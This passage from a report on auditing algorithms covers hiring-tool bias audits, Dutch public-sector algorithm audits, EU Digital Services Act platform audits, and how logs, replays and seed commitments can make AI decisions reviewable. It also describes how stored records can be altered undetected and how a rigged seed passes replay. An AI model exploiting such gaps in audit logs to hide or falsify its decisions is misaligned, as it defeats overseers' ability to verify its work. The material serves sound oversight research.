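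pymetrics gave computer scientists at Northeastern University access to its source code and documentation. The company had promised to test every model against the four-fifths rule before a client used it, and the researchers checked whether the code really did this. They also checked whether the models used applicants' sex or race to make predictions, and whether an employee could get around the safeguards. The tool passed. This was strong process evidence for a narrow claim, but the researchers didn't test whether people who do well in the games also do well in the job.

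HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its hiring tool. ORCAA relied mainly on documents and on interviews with employers, applicants and others with a stake in the tool. It examined only one use, a set of ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers.

Both companies paid for their own audits. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports the Northeastern researchers' audit of pymetrics, but four of its eight authors worked for the company, including the chief executive, Frida Polli. Readers can at least see what the researchers tested, whereas HireVue made its report available only to people who accepted restrictions on how they used it.

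The companies also used the results differently. Polli suggested that the pymetrics audit could be a model for complying with the law New York was then considering. HireVue announced in January 2021 that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, objected that an audit of one use could not support such a broad claim. His criticism seems right, since an audit of tests for graduates would not have detected a bias in, for example, HireVue's tests for experienced managers.

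New York's Local Law 144 requires almost the opposite of the pymetrics audit. An auditor can calculate every required figure from a table of applicants and results, without seeing any code. These figures reveal differences in outcomes that a code review might miss, but don't explain them.

### Would the same applicant get the same score twice?

New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to check whether a hiring tool would give the same applicant the same result twice. That mattered less when tools applied fixed formulas, but many employers can now use a language model to read CVs.

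*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested whether AI models rate CVs consistently by having each model score the same CVs in three runs. It measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 means identical scores. Three models reached 0.90 or more and most of the others were between 0.75 and 0.90, but two had poor agreement. In several cases, a model ranked the CVs in a similar order even though its scores moved up or down. An employer that invites the best ten applicants would then notice little difference, but one that invites everyone above 70 points might get a much longer or shorter list.

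Rankings can also be unstable near the cut-off. In the experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues, tied scores were one reason two GPT-6 models' shortlists changed from run to run. If three applicants tie for the last two places, a one-point change decides who misses out. Employers could partly solve this by inviting everyone who ties. JEV, a specialised decision model in the same experiment, gave nearly identical scores each time, so employers don't have to accept this much variation.

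Small changes between runs can also affect the audit. Suppose the manufacturer reruns its tool on the same 200 applicants and it again advances 70, but four of the places go to women instead of men. The tool now advances 34 women and 36 men, and the impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.94. An auditor who uses records of real decisions at least measures what happened to the applicants, but one who runs test CVs through the tool should do so several times, since an employer could otherwise publish the most favourable run.

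Replacing the model could have a larger effect. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models standing in for recruiters gave differing final judgements on 39% of CVs. These were separate models, not successive versions of one tool, so an ordinary update would probably change fewer decisions.

Auditors could also test whether irrelevant changes to a CV affect the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) describes one such test. The tool scores each CV separately, and the researchers note which of two applicants ranks higher. They then change how the CVs are presented, but not the qualifications, and count how often the order reverses. Some reversals will be due to chance, so an auditor would have to compare this with how often the order reverses when nothing changes.

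### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Anyone can check a narrow audit, which is its main advantage. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed contained an impact ratio above 1, which the law's definition makes impossible because no group can do better than the most successful one. The researchers could spot this in the published tables without access to any tool. An inspector in New York can often check an audit just by dividing one number by another, while challenging an audit firm's use of AI under the FRC's guidance requires an argument about professional judgement.

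A narrow audit can also be cheap. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that automates much of the work. They run and work for a company that offers it, but they report problems with the law's metrics and data requirements. Researchers can also compare tools because every auditor calculates the same ratio, although the inconsistent use of pooled and test data makes this harder.

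Critics object that such an audit certifies too little, and some companies have made the problem worse by overstating their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues point out that the vendor's public report didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants.

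The law would be more useful if it also required a margin of error, the tool's version number, the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses, and the share of decisions that change when the tool scores a sample of CVs again. None of these requires access to source code, and an inspector could check most of them easily. But employers already have a reason to withhold unfavourable audits, and more revealing audits would strengthen it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. That would stop employers from quietly replacing an old report, but the agency would still need to know which employers use such tools to notice a missing audit.

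## What did public auditors and accountancy firms find in algorithms already in use?

An auditor in New York can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratios without finding out who maintains the tool or who can change it. National audit offices, which check how governments spend money and carry out policy, have focused on these questions. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published requirements for government algorithms in 2021 because the government had none. A year later it applied them to nine algorithms, and six failed.

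The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) describes the nine. Seven were technically simple, such as the decision tree (a fixed series of questions) that assessed applications for housing benefit. The other two were an image-recognition system that checked passport photos and a learning system that the police used to predict where and when crime was likely. Four of the simple ones could automatically approve applications that met every condition, and an official reviewed the other applications. The Court chose algorithms that had large effects on people and that it thought most likely to be misused, so its results don't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient.

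### How the Court reached its verdicts

The requirements cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. For each risk, the organisation had to explain how it limited the risk and supply supporting documents. The Court's staff used these documents, interviews, and their observations during the interviews to judge each safeguard effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. One high risk on an important element was enough to fail the algorithm.

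The Court does not mention rerunning the algorithms in its description of its method. None of its 24 questions about the model and data is about whether an auditor could rebuild the model or reproduce an earlier output. The Court did want records of design choices, checks that compare the algorithm's inputs with its outputs, and logs showing when someone changed the algorithm, all of which help with reconstruction. It saw most of the models and could explain in outline how they worked, so it could probably have run made-up applications through the simple ones, as a financial auditor does with a conventional invoice program.

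The three algorithms that passed were all simple. One matched traffic fines to addresses, one assessed whether people were medically fit to drive, and one sent local authorities signals for checking welfare payments.

Three other algorithms, which handled housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, failed mainly on IT management. The agencies could not show that only the right staff could access or change them. A decision tree would pass any replay test while its rules stay the same, but the benefits office didn't know who could edit those rules. One correct result would therefore prove little about the rest of the year, as with the manufacturer's conventional invoice program.

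The remaining three algorithms, at the police, the migration department and the passport agency, each had several weaknesses. The passport agency had outsourced its photo checker under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency could not verify that the software still worked as intended and did not know which features of a photo the software used. If the software rejected people of one nationality more often, the agency might not have noticed.

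There was also little evidence about outcomes. The agency that paid pandemic support used its experience to improve later versions of the algorithm, but had not analysed how its awards differed from what businesses applied for. The Court concluded that nobody could tell whether the agency had approved and refused the right applications. Organisations that process large numbers of cases often assumed that the algorithm was working if it produced no error messages. But an application may drop out of the system without producing one, and the organisation would find it only by comparing, say, the 10,000 applications that went in with the 9,990 decisions that came out.

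### What the paperwork could not settle

Most of the organisations did not check for bias, and an audit based on documents cannot show what those checks would have found, so the Court could not rule bias out. The police had collected data on nationality but did not use it in their calculations. However, their system learned from past crime records, which partly reflect where officers had looked for crime. According to a minister's answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Court could not conclude whether the selection criteria were discriminatory without looking deeper into the algorithm.

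In a later answer, published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister also objected that the Court had judged the police against the EU's general data protection law, although a separate law covers police data. The Court had marked the police down for not having a privacy assessment of their system, but the police had concluded that the police data law did not require one. The Court had already defended its requirements in general terms, saying they were based on existing laws and standards. It had drawn them up in consultation with many government organisations.

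In a more recent Dutch case, justice ministry inspectors found that the probation service had been using swapped formulas since 2018 to assess whether offenders were likely to reoffend (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). Rerunning an assessment with those formulas would have reproduced the same wrong score, so finding the mistake required comparing the formulas in use with the intended ones.

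### Yearly audits since 2022

After the 2022 audit, the Dutch government asked its own IT and privacy officers whether it could responsibly keep using the six algorithms, and they said it could. Some of the organisations wholly or partly rejected the Court's conclusions, and the Court called the responses of the police and the migration department worrying.

The Court now examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audits, according to a 2025 letter from the Dutch interior ministry, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, Court staff members van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that audited organisations have greatly improved their privacy records, though the two are judging the effect of their own institution's work. They also found that auditors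 and agencies still have no standard way to deal with bias.

Three audits a year cover only a small part of what the government uses. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems, many of them experimental, that 70 organisations were using or had used. For more than half of the systems, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the opportunities. Only 5% of all the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms.

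In May 2026 the Court reported on iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to search sensor data for suspicious behaviour. On motorways, cameras read number plates and the system flags cars that fit a profile. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and the police may use it for no more than a year. But the motorway team did not track what happened after a hit, so the Court could not establish how many hits officers followed up or how many of those produced a result. The police therefore had fairly good evidence about their procedures but almost none about results. A profile that mostly flagged innocent drivers could have met many of the same requirements, although officers do adjust profiles based on experience.

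### Rebuilding a model is not replaying a decision

Learning systems are harder to audit than decision trees, and public auditors had little guidance on them, so the audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK wrote *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, calls the guide the first internationally agreed paper of its kind and says the guide draws on pilot audits and earlier audits of ordinary software. The guide includes a catalogue for auditors to work from. The UK's National Audit Office was partly preparing for the future, because its auditors had not yet come across many machine-learning models in public decision-making, according to its *How to audit artificial intelligence models*.

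An auditor with the training data, code and settings could try to train a model again, but the result may differ from the original because training usually involves chance. The Australian Government's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for public agencies, allows for this by telling agencies to track their experiments so that they can achieve "similar model performance with the same dataset". This is much less demanding than requiring identical decisions. If the original and rebuilt models are each right about 90% of applicants, they may still disagree about as many as 20%, because they can be wrong about different people. Rebuilding the model can confirm that the agency's account of its development is plausible, but the rebuilt model might approve an applicant whom the original refused. To replay a decision, the agency has to keep the original model and the applicant's data. The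 same standard suggests logging inputs, outputs, the system version and who changed it, which would at least allow a reconstruction.

### The yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. Platforms already published reports about themselves, but critics had long regarded these as public relations (Zornetta, 2026). The audits were supposed to make such disclosures verifiable.

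Auditors must give reasonable assurance, the same level as in an audit of annual accounts. For each duty, they conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that breaks one minor duty therefore gets the same overall opinion as one that breaks twenty, so the separate conclusions matter more.

The European Commission's detailed rules also require auditors to analyse evidence of compliance, including evidence about algorithmic systems. If auditors still have reasonable doubts, they must run tests, which can include tests of the algorithms themselves. But an auditor who hasn't tested an algorithm is less likely to develop the doubts that would make a test compulsory.

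Nineteen providers published the first DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of them in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not one of the four big accountancy firms. Holznagel's findings cover only this first round. Platforms have had to commission new audits every year since, and the firms may have changed their methods.

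### No assurance about the algorithms

A recommender system chooses which posts or videos each user sees. Platforms must disclose its main parameters and offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. They must also assess and reduce the risks their services, including recommender systems, pose to society.

EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender models and found that the main parameters matched what the company had published. But in a section on inherent limitations, EY said it had reached no opinion, and gave no assurance of any kind, about how YouTube's algorithmic systems were designed, run or monitored. It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended or with enough precision, and may repeat the biases of the people who programmed them. Holznagel found similar statements in the other EY audits and in those by KPMG and Deloitte.

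An auditor can check whether a platform published the right parameters without judging how well its recommendations work. But EY's explanation is a poor reason to withhold all assurance, because when a clerk works inconsistently, auditors test more of the clerk's work. The limitation matters most for the duty to reduce risks, because an auditor can't judge a platform's measures against, for example, addictive recommendations without knowing how the system behaves.

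On that duty, the auditors mostly reviewed procedures. EY inspected how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel found no clear sign that EY had questioned the scoring or reached its own view of the risks.

Tests of the platforms themselves were also limited. To check that Facebook confirms receipt when someone reports illegal content, EY inspected "a submission" and found that Facebook had sent the confirmation automatically. One case may be enough for a fixed function like this, but it would prove little about a recommender system, whose output depends on the user's history and on what other people have posted that day. An auditor can't replay last month's feed without that data, but could set up many test accounts with different habits and compare their feeds.

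A much simpler test would have been to switch off profiling on Facebook, close the app and open it again. Campaigners had complained that the setting didn't last. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this as a problem, probably because it had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

### Declining to conclude

The auditors also left out duties that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Both sets included duties to assess and reduce risks to society. EY argued that it could not obtain "sufficient appropriate evidence" for an opinion because the investigation might turn up significant contrary evidence. Yet it also stated that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully and had not restricted its work.

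The Act allows for gaps, since an auditor who was unable to examine something must explain why. Holznagel objects that nothing in it expressly allows auditors to skip a duty because of an investigation, and that these are the duties where an audit would be most useful. The objection is persuasive, because someone else may always hold evidence that an auditor hasn't seen, and the standard requires only enough evidence to support a conclusion. FTI Consulting showed that a duty can be audited during an investigation. It audited X's risk assessments while the Commission was also investigating them, and reported that it had "not seen evidence" that X had carried them out in a robust and effective way.

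### Who decides what "timely" means?

Many duties in the Act use words such as "timely" or "frequently" without giving a number, so an auditor needs something more exact to test against. In its audit of Facebook, EY generally used the text of the law as its criterion and added "management's definition" where Meta had one. Meta defined timely handling of users' complaints as 72 hours. It also decided that its measures against people who frequently post illegal content would begin at seven violations in a year, with a 24-hour block limited to particular countries.

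Suppose an auditor picks 60 complaints at random and finds that Facebook answered all of them within 72 hours. That is good evidence that Facebook usually meets its own limit, but it does not show that 72 hours is timely. If Meta had set a 24-hour limit, the same 60 answers might have led to a negative conclusion under the same law.

In its defence, EY can point to its contract and report, where it agreed with Meta not to provide "opinions of legal interpretation" and stated that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's responsibility. The Commission's rules partly support this position, because they require auditors to define their criteria on the basis of information from the platform, including its own benchmarks. There is also a practical argument that if each audit firm interpreted the law for itself, 72 hours might be timely for one platform and late for another.

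Holznagel replies that the Act requires auditors to assess compliance with the law, not with a company's reading of it. Holznagel thinks the rule about benchmarks can only mean that auditor and platform should use compatible measurements. Differing interpretations would help regulators, platforms and auditors work towards a shared one. The firms could also have made more use of the "positive with comments" conclusion, which the Commission's rules provide and which lets an auditor accept that a platform has complied but still criticise the benchmark.

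Leaving the definitions to platforms doesn't produce consistency either. The European Commission expected the reports to give the public a basis for comparison. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, compared the first audits of recommender systems and concluded that the audits' effectiveness depends on which firm does the work and how it defines key terms. The think tank interface had warned in *Auditing recommender systems* that the lack of concrete guidelines could encourage "audit-washing", in which an audit makes a company look more accountable than it is.

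FTI's audit of X suggests that auditors can set some benchmarks themselves. FTI used specific readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear, and it disclosed the standard it applied. Readers can therefore see what X had to achieve, even if they disagree with the choice of test.

An independent board could also set the benchmarks, instead of the auditor or the platform. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose one for AI audits in general, because they think industry standards lack credibility and fixed regulations soon go out of date. For the Digital Services Act, such a board could start with time limits and a standard set of test accounts. Standards for risks to society would be harder to set, because people disagree about what counts as harm and how to measure it.

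## Can a complete record stand in for a replay?

An auditor who can't replay last month's feed or last year's trading has to work from records. *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* sets a strict condition for this: the preserved record must leave only one possible result. The paper's name for this condition is record-determinism. In terms of probability, every record r must have a decision d for which

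P(d | r) = 1

Suppose the bank keeps the bakery's application, the lending policy, the prompt and the name of the model, and the model approves the loan in 60% of runs on that material. The record is compatible with both approval and refusal, so under the strict condition nobody can audit the decision. A system that uses randomness can still pass if the record also captures every source of it, because the result then follows from the record. The paper distinguishes this kind of audit from statistical audits, which draw conclusions about many decisions at once, for example by checking a random sample of last year's refusals.

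If the bank stores its answer, "refuse", in the record, the record trivially fixes the outcome. Requiring the record to fix the outcome is therefore only interesting if a reviewer must be able to derive the answer from the rest of the record. A reviewer who could do so would catch a clerk who had changed "approve" to "refuse" in the file. But a copy of the answer that the bank couldn't edit would also expose the clerk, and would work with any model.

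Courts, regulators and auditors don't necessarily expect to reproduce individual decisions. Courts and auditors have always reviewed loan officers' decisions, even though two officers can read the same file and disagree. SR 26-2, the US guidance on bank models, doesn't call for reproducing past outputs either.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act has a general logging requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and for assessing people's credit. According to *Article 12* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose". They must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help the provider and the user monitor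 the system.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a tool that screens CVs, Article 12 doesn't mention the prompt, the model version or the random seed. It doesn't require anyone to rerun a decision or reproduce its output.

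Engineers may still choose to log more. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* links the article to logs of each input, version numbers for data, and a run identifier that lets a company reconstruct how it produced a model. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed system logs are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. At the bank, a log of inputs and outputs would show that a loan officer confirmed the model's refusal, but not whether the officer had opened the bakery's accounts first.

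Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so an employer that rents a hiring tool may have the score it received while the vendor has any records that would explain it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the retention period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

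None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start at December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Duties for the first group would otherwise have started on August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. A system on the market before its start date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the duties if the tool's design never changes significantly.

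The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order companies to keep any data and documents the Office needs to check compliance. This power covers only the systems the Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems on the largest online platforms. An order also can't restore a log the company has already deleted.

### Making a second run match

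To rerun a decision exactly, a company has to keep everything that could change it the same. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) lists the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule, the state of the surrounding systems, and the parser, the program that extracts a decision from the model's text.

The log must also record what the software did, which Khatchadourian's own older logs didn't always do. They recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests hadn't set one. They also didn't distinguish the model's answers from the defaults the software supplied when the parser found no valid decision. If the bank's software defaulted to "refuse" in the same way, the bakery's record might show a refusal that no model had given.

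The next step is to switch on batch-invariant routines, so that other customers' requests no longer affect the rounding. Without these routines, fixing the seed doesn't guarantee a matching run. If the model is rented, only the provider can install them.

Khatchadourian and Franco measured how consistent models' outputs are when a user controls only the settings. They gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions about companies' annual reports, writing client summaries, and writing database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature 16 times, 480 runs in all. At temperature zero, the two smallest models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), produced identical text every time. On the questions about annual reports, two larger models were consistent in 75% and 56% of runs. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in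 only 12.5%, or two runs in 16, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 36%.

They conclude that small models are better suited to regulated work. But they tested only five models, which came from different makers and didn't all run on the same service, so the results can't show that size is the cause. Their main measure also required identical text, so it counted harmless changes in wording as failures. Stability also depended on the task, since database queries stayed stable even at a temperature of 0.2, while answers about the annual reports did not.

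### Serving back saved answers

A company that can't reproduce its model's answers can store them. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes software that does this for AI agents. Each time the agent sends a request to the model, the software computes a hash of the whole request, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and stores the model's answer under that hash. During a replay, the software goes through the steps again, and when it reaches the same request, it returns the stored answer instead of calling the model. It stores and returns the results of the agent's tools, such as a database search, in the same way.

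In strict mode, the software compares each new event with the log and stops at the first difference. If one step had used the current time without recording it, the replay would fail there, and the company would know what was missing from the log. Nakajima's demonstration, an agent that researches three companies for an investor, produces the same 671 events every time, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. But its answers come from stored examples, so the demonstration shows that the storage works but does not test a live model. Nakajima acknowledges that fresh runs of the agent are not repeatable.

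For the bakery, a successful replay of this kind would show that the log contains everything the later steps needed, but not that the model had answered "refuse". If someone had changed the stored answer, and the later entries to match, the replay would return the changed version.

The saved steps can also help the bank investigate a mistake. Suppose the agent misread the bakery's income at step 150 of 200. The bank can copy the log up to that point, correct the figure and continue, paying only for the remaining steps. The model's new answers can vary by chance, so the bank would need several continuations to learn whether the error had mattered.

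### Committing to a seed before the draw

Some decisions use chance on purpose. Suppose a city has 50 flats and 2,000 eligible applicants, and a computer draws lots. The official in charge tries different seeds until a friend wins, which takes about 40 attempts on average, then records the last seed and deletes the rest. Anyone who reruns the program with the recorded seed gets the same winners, so the draw satisfies record-determinism even though the official rigged it.

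Kroll and colleagues recommended in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the agency commit itself in advance, in a way that others can check later. The city could first publish a hash of the applicant list, the program and a long secret number. It would then wait for an unpredictable random value from a public source and combine it with the secret number to make the seed. After the draw, it would reveal the secret number to a reviewer, who could check it against the hash and rerun the program. The city can't pick a favourable seed because it doesn't know the public value when it commits, and outsiders can't work out the winners early because they don't know the secret number.

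If the city dislikes the result, it could still claim a technical fault and redo the draw, so the rules have to state beforehand what happens to an abandoned draw. The method also requires a program that always gives the same result from the same seed. That is easy for a lottery but difficult for a language model, and impossible when the provider doesn't let customers set a seed.

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a way to check whether a company trained a model as it promised. The company seals a record of every training step before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to rerun. This works because Xia, Xu and Wang could repeat the training exactly. In separate tests, they reproduced 2,100 steps to the last digit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An auditor who reruns ten of 200 steps has a 5% chance of selecting a false step if there is only one, and about a 41%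 chance of selecting at least one if there are ten.

The bank could seal its loan decisions every night by sending a hash of them to an outside party. An auditor would then know that nobody had changed an entry since that night, though a clerk could have falsified it that afternoon. Xia and colleagues also warn that a valid hash doesn't prove that the company did the computation.

### The same decision by different routes

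An agent can reach the same decision twice after doing different things. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* compared 2,957 stored runs on invented financial cases. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled errors in trading data, it gave the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, where a trade had a negative price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool that refers a case to a person. Conversely, GPT-OSS-20B repeated the same sequence of tools on three compliance cases but changed its decision.

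*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the comparison in July 2026 with newer models, again on invented cases. Each model handled 100 cases three times, and the results cover the cases with complete records. The table gives the average share of runs that matched the most common result for that case.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
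| Names and order of the tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, order, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, so 45% means that the full sequence rarely repeated. Some of the differences are harmless, since the test counts a reworded reason for escalating a case as a different input. Others change the evidence. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order each time and always escalated, but its search term found no history in one run and an entry covering 50 earlier cases in the other two. An auditor would need a log of the tools' inputs and results to notice this, because the tool names were identical.

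Khatchadourian also tested whether comparing records with each other reveals missing entries. Two small models each reconciled accounts in eight simple cases, three times per case, for 48 runs. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from every record and, in another version, deleted every tool call. The records still agreed perfectly because they all lacked the same calls. Checking for the tools that a case required caught only half of the altered records. Comparing the records with a second log, kept by the component that ran the tools, caught all 48.

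To show that its record is complete, a company therefore needs a second record from another source, because replaying the first one several times isn't enough. Financial auditors similarly compare a company's books with its bank statements. For the bakery's loan, the credit agency's log of requests could show whether the agent had looked up the credit file.

### Records that an auditor can search

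Even a complete record is of little use if the auditor can't find the relevant parts. Mao, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) with a system that turns a written request into a trading strategy. AI agents write the code, conventional software checks it and runs it on past prices, and a model reviews the result. If the model approves, the system freezes that version for use.

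The researchers used 44 records from 30 tasks. Nothing had gone wrong in 16 of the records. In the other 28, they had added a comment to the strategy's file after approval. The system blocked the changed file in 14 of these and, with a safeguard switched off, froze it in the other 14. The researchers then asked GPT-5.5 to act as auditor and find the evidence needed to replay each record.

| Records given to the auditor | Evidence found | Successful replays |
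|---|---|---|
| Organised by type, with links between files | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files with numbers instead of names, and no links | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The zero for the unorganised files is partly a result of the test's design. A full replay needed at least 16 items, but the auditor could make only 12 lookups, and only the organised records could return several items per lookup. A human auditor with a week to search would probably have completed some of the replays. The test still shows how much time good organisation can save, and real auditors have limited time too.

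In these replays, the software reran the conventional checks on stored market prices but reused the model's saved verdict. Mao and colleagues counted a replay as successful if the checks gave the recorded outcome again and the files were the right ones, even if the trading results differed.

The 44 successes include the 14 cases in which the system had frozen a file that nobody had approved, because the replay correctly reproduced the mistake. Likewise, if a rerun of the bakery's application produced the same refusal, that would show only that the system was stable. To find out whether the refusal was right, someone has to compare the bakery's accounts with the lending policy, which they can do from a complete and reliable record without a replay.

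### Storage, privacy and retired models

Complete records usually take up little storage. If each of the manufacturer's invoice checks left 200 kilobytes of text, a year's 80,000 checks would take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Making exact reruns possible can take more memory. Zhou and colleagues compared fraud detectors that analyse networks of Bitcoin transactions, and the one that avoided random sampling needed five times as much memory as the most accurate one, which did use sampling.

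Privacy is a more serious problem, because a complete record contains everything the applicant submitted. The bank has to weigh the chance of a later complaint against its duty under data protection law not to keep personal data longer than necessary. datenschutz notizen describes the AI Act's six months as a baseline for keeping logs, but a rejected applicant may complain after eight months. The bank could delete the file and keep only its hash. If the applicant still had a copy, the hash would confirm that it was the same file, but nobody could recover the contents from the hash.

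Outside review adds to the problem because an auditor using Xia and colleagues' method sees the client's training data. Cryptographers are developing proofs that would let a company show it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data, but generating them takes a lot of computing power.

When a provider retires a model, the bank can still retrieve the model's saved answers, but it can no longer rerun the application. Training a replacement on the same data doesn't solve this. Zhou and colleagues trained their fraud detectors with 50 different seeds, and even for the detector that avoided random sampling, 30% of the labels changed with the seed.

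The bank therefore has to do its repeat runs while the model is still available. It could run each borderline application 20 times on the day of the decision and store all the answers. When the provider announces a retirement date, the bank could do the same for a random sample of past refusals, using the stored inputs. An auditor who arrives a year later could then see what the model answered and roughly how close the decision had been.

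## Is evidence about the process enough for the person who was refused?

An auditor can use good records to find out how often the bank's model was right. The bakery's owner wants to know whether it was right about the bakery, and she can't learn that from an average.

Suppose the bank decided 10,000 applications last year, and an auditor estimates that 97% of the decisions followed the lending policy, so about 300 did not. If the bank refused 2,000 businesses, and 200 of the 300 mistakes were refusals, then the chance that the bakery was wrongly refused is 10%, not the 3% error rate for all decisions. That 10% is an average across clear-cut refusals and close calls. A larger sample would make it more precise but wouldn't show whether the bakery's refusal was clear-cut or close. For that, someone has to look at the bakery's own file, and the owner needs to know what to dispute.

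### Reasons for a refusal in the US

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the US law against discrimination in lending, and *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains its rules on refusals. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Saying that the applicant fell short of internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

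A business that is refused a loan has nearly the same rights as a consumer if its revenue is $1 million or less. A larger business gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days. The lender can also require a smaller business to ask, and then has 30 days to reply, so the reasons may arrive four months after the application. If the lender waits until then to work out the reasons, it may have to use a newer version of the model than the one used to refuse the loan.

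The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or how long would have been enough.

Even a conventional scorecard can produce two different lawful reasons for the same refusal. The CFPB lets a lender compare a refused applicant with either applicants who barely passed or all applicants. Suppose the bakery gets 20 points for cash flow and 15 for trading history. Applicants who barely passed average 32 and 20, so the bakery falls furthest short on cash flow. All applicants average 34 and 35, so it falls furthest short on trading history. The bank scored both factors, but the owner would respond differently to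 each reason.

In April this year, the CFPB issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from the regulation, as its *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. Under that test, a lending practice could be illegal because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The change took effect on July 21, and the written arguments in a lawsuit against it will continue until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Lenders must still give reasons for refusals, and this duty now matters more because unequal refusal rates are not enough to establish a violation under the new rule. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore depends more on what the lender discloses. In May the CFPB also removed reasons for refusal from the data that small-business lenders must report, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare them.

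### The procedure "actually applied" in the EU

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. But the score that Dun & Bradstreet later disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, and the company explained only that it had weighted certain data about her equally.

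A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert wanted her to have the formula, her data, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. CK could then have recalculated her own score, which is close to a replay.

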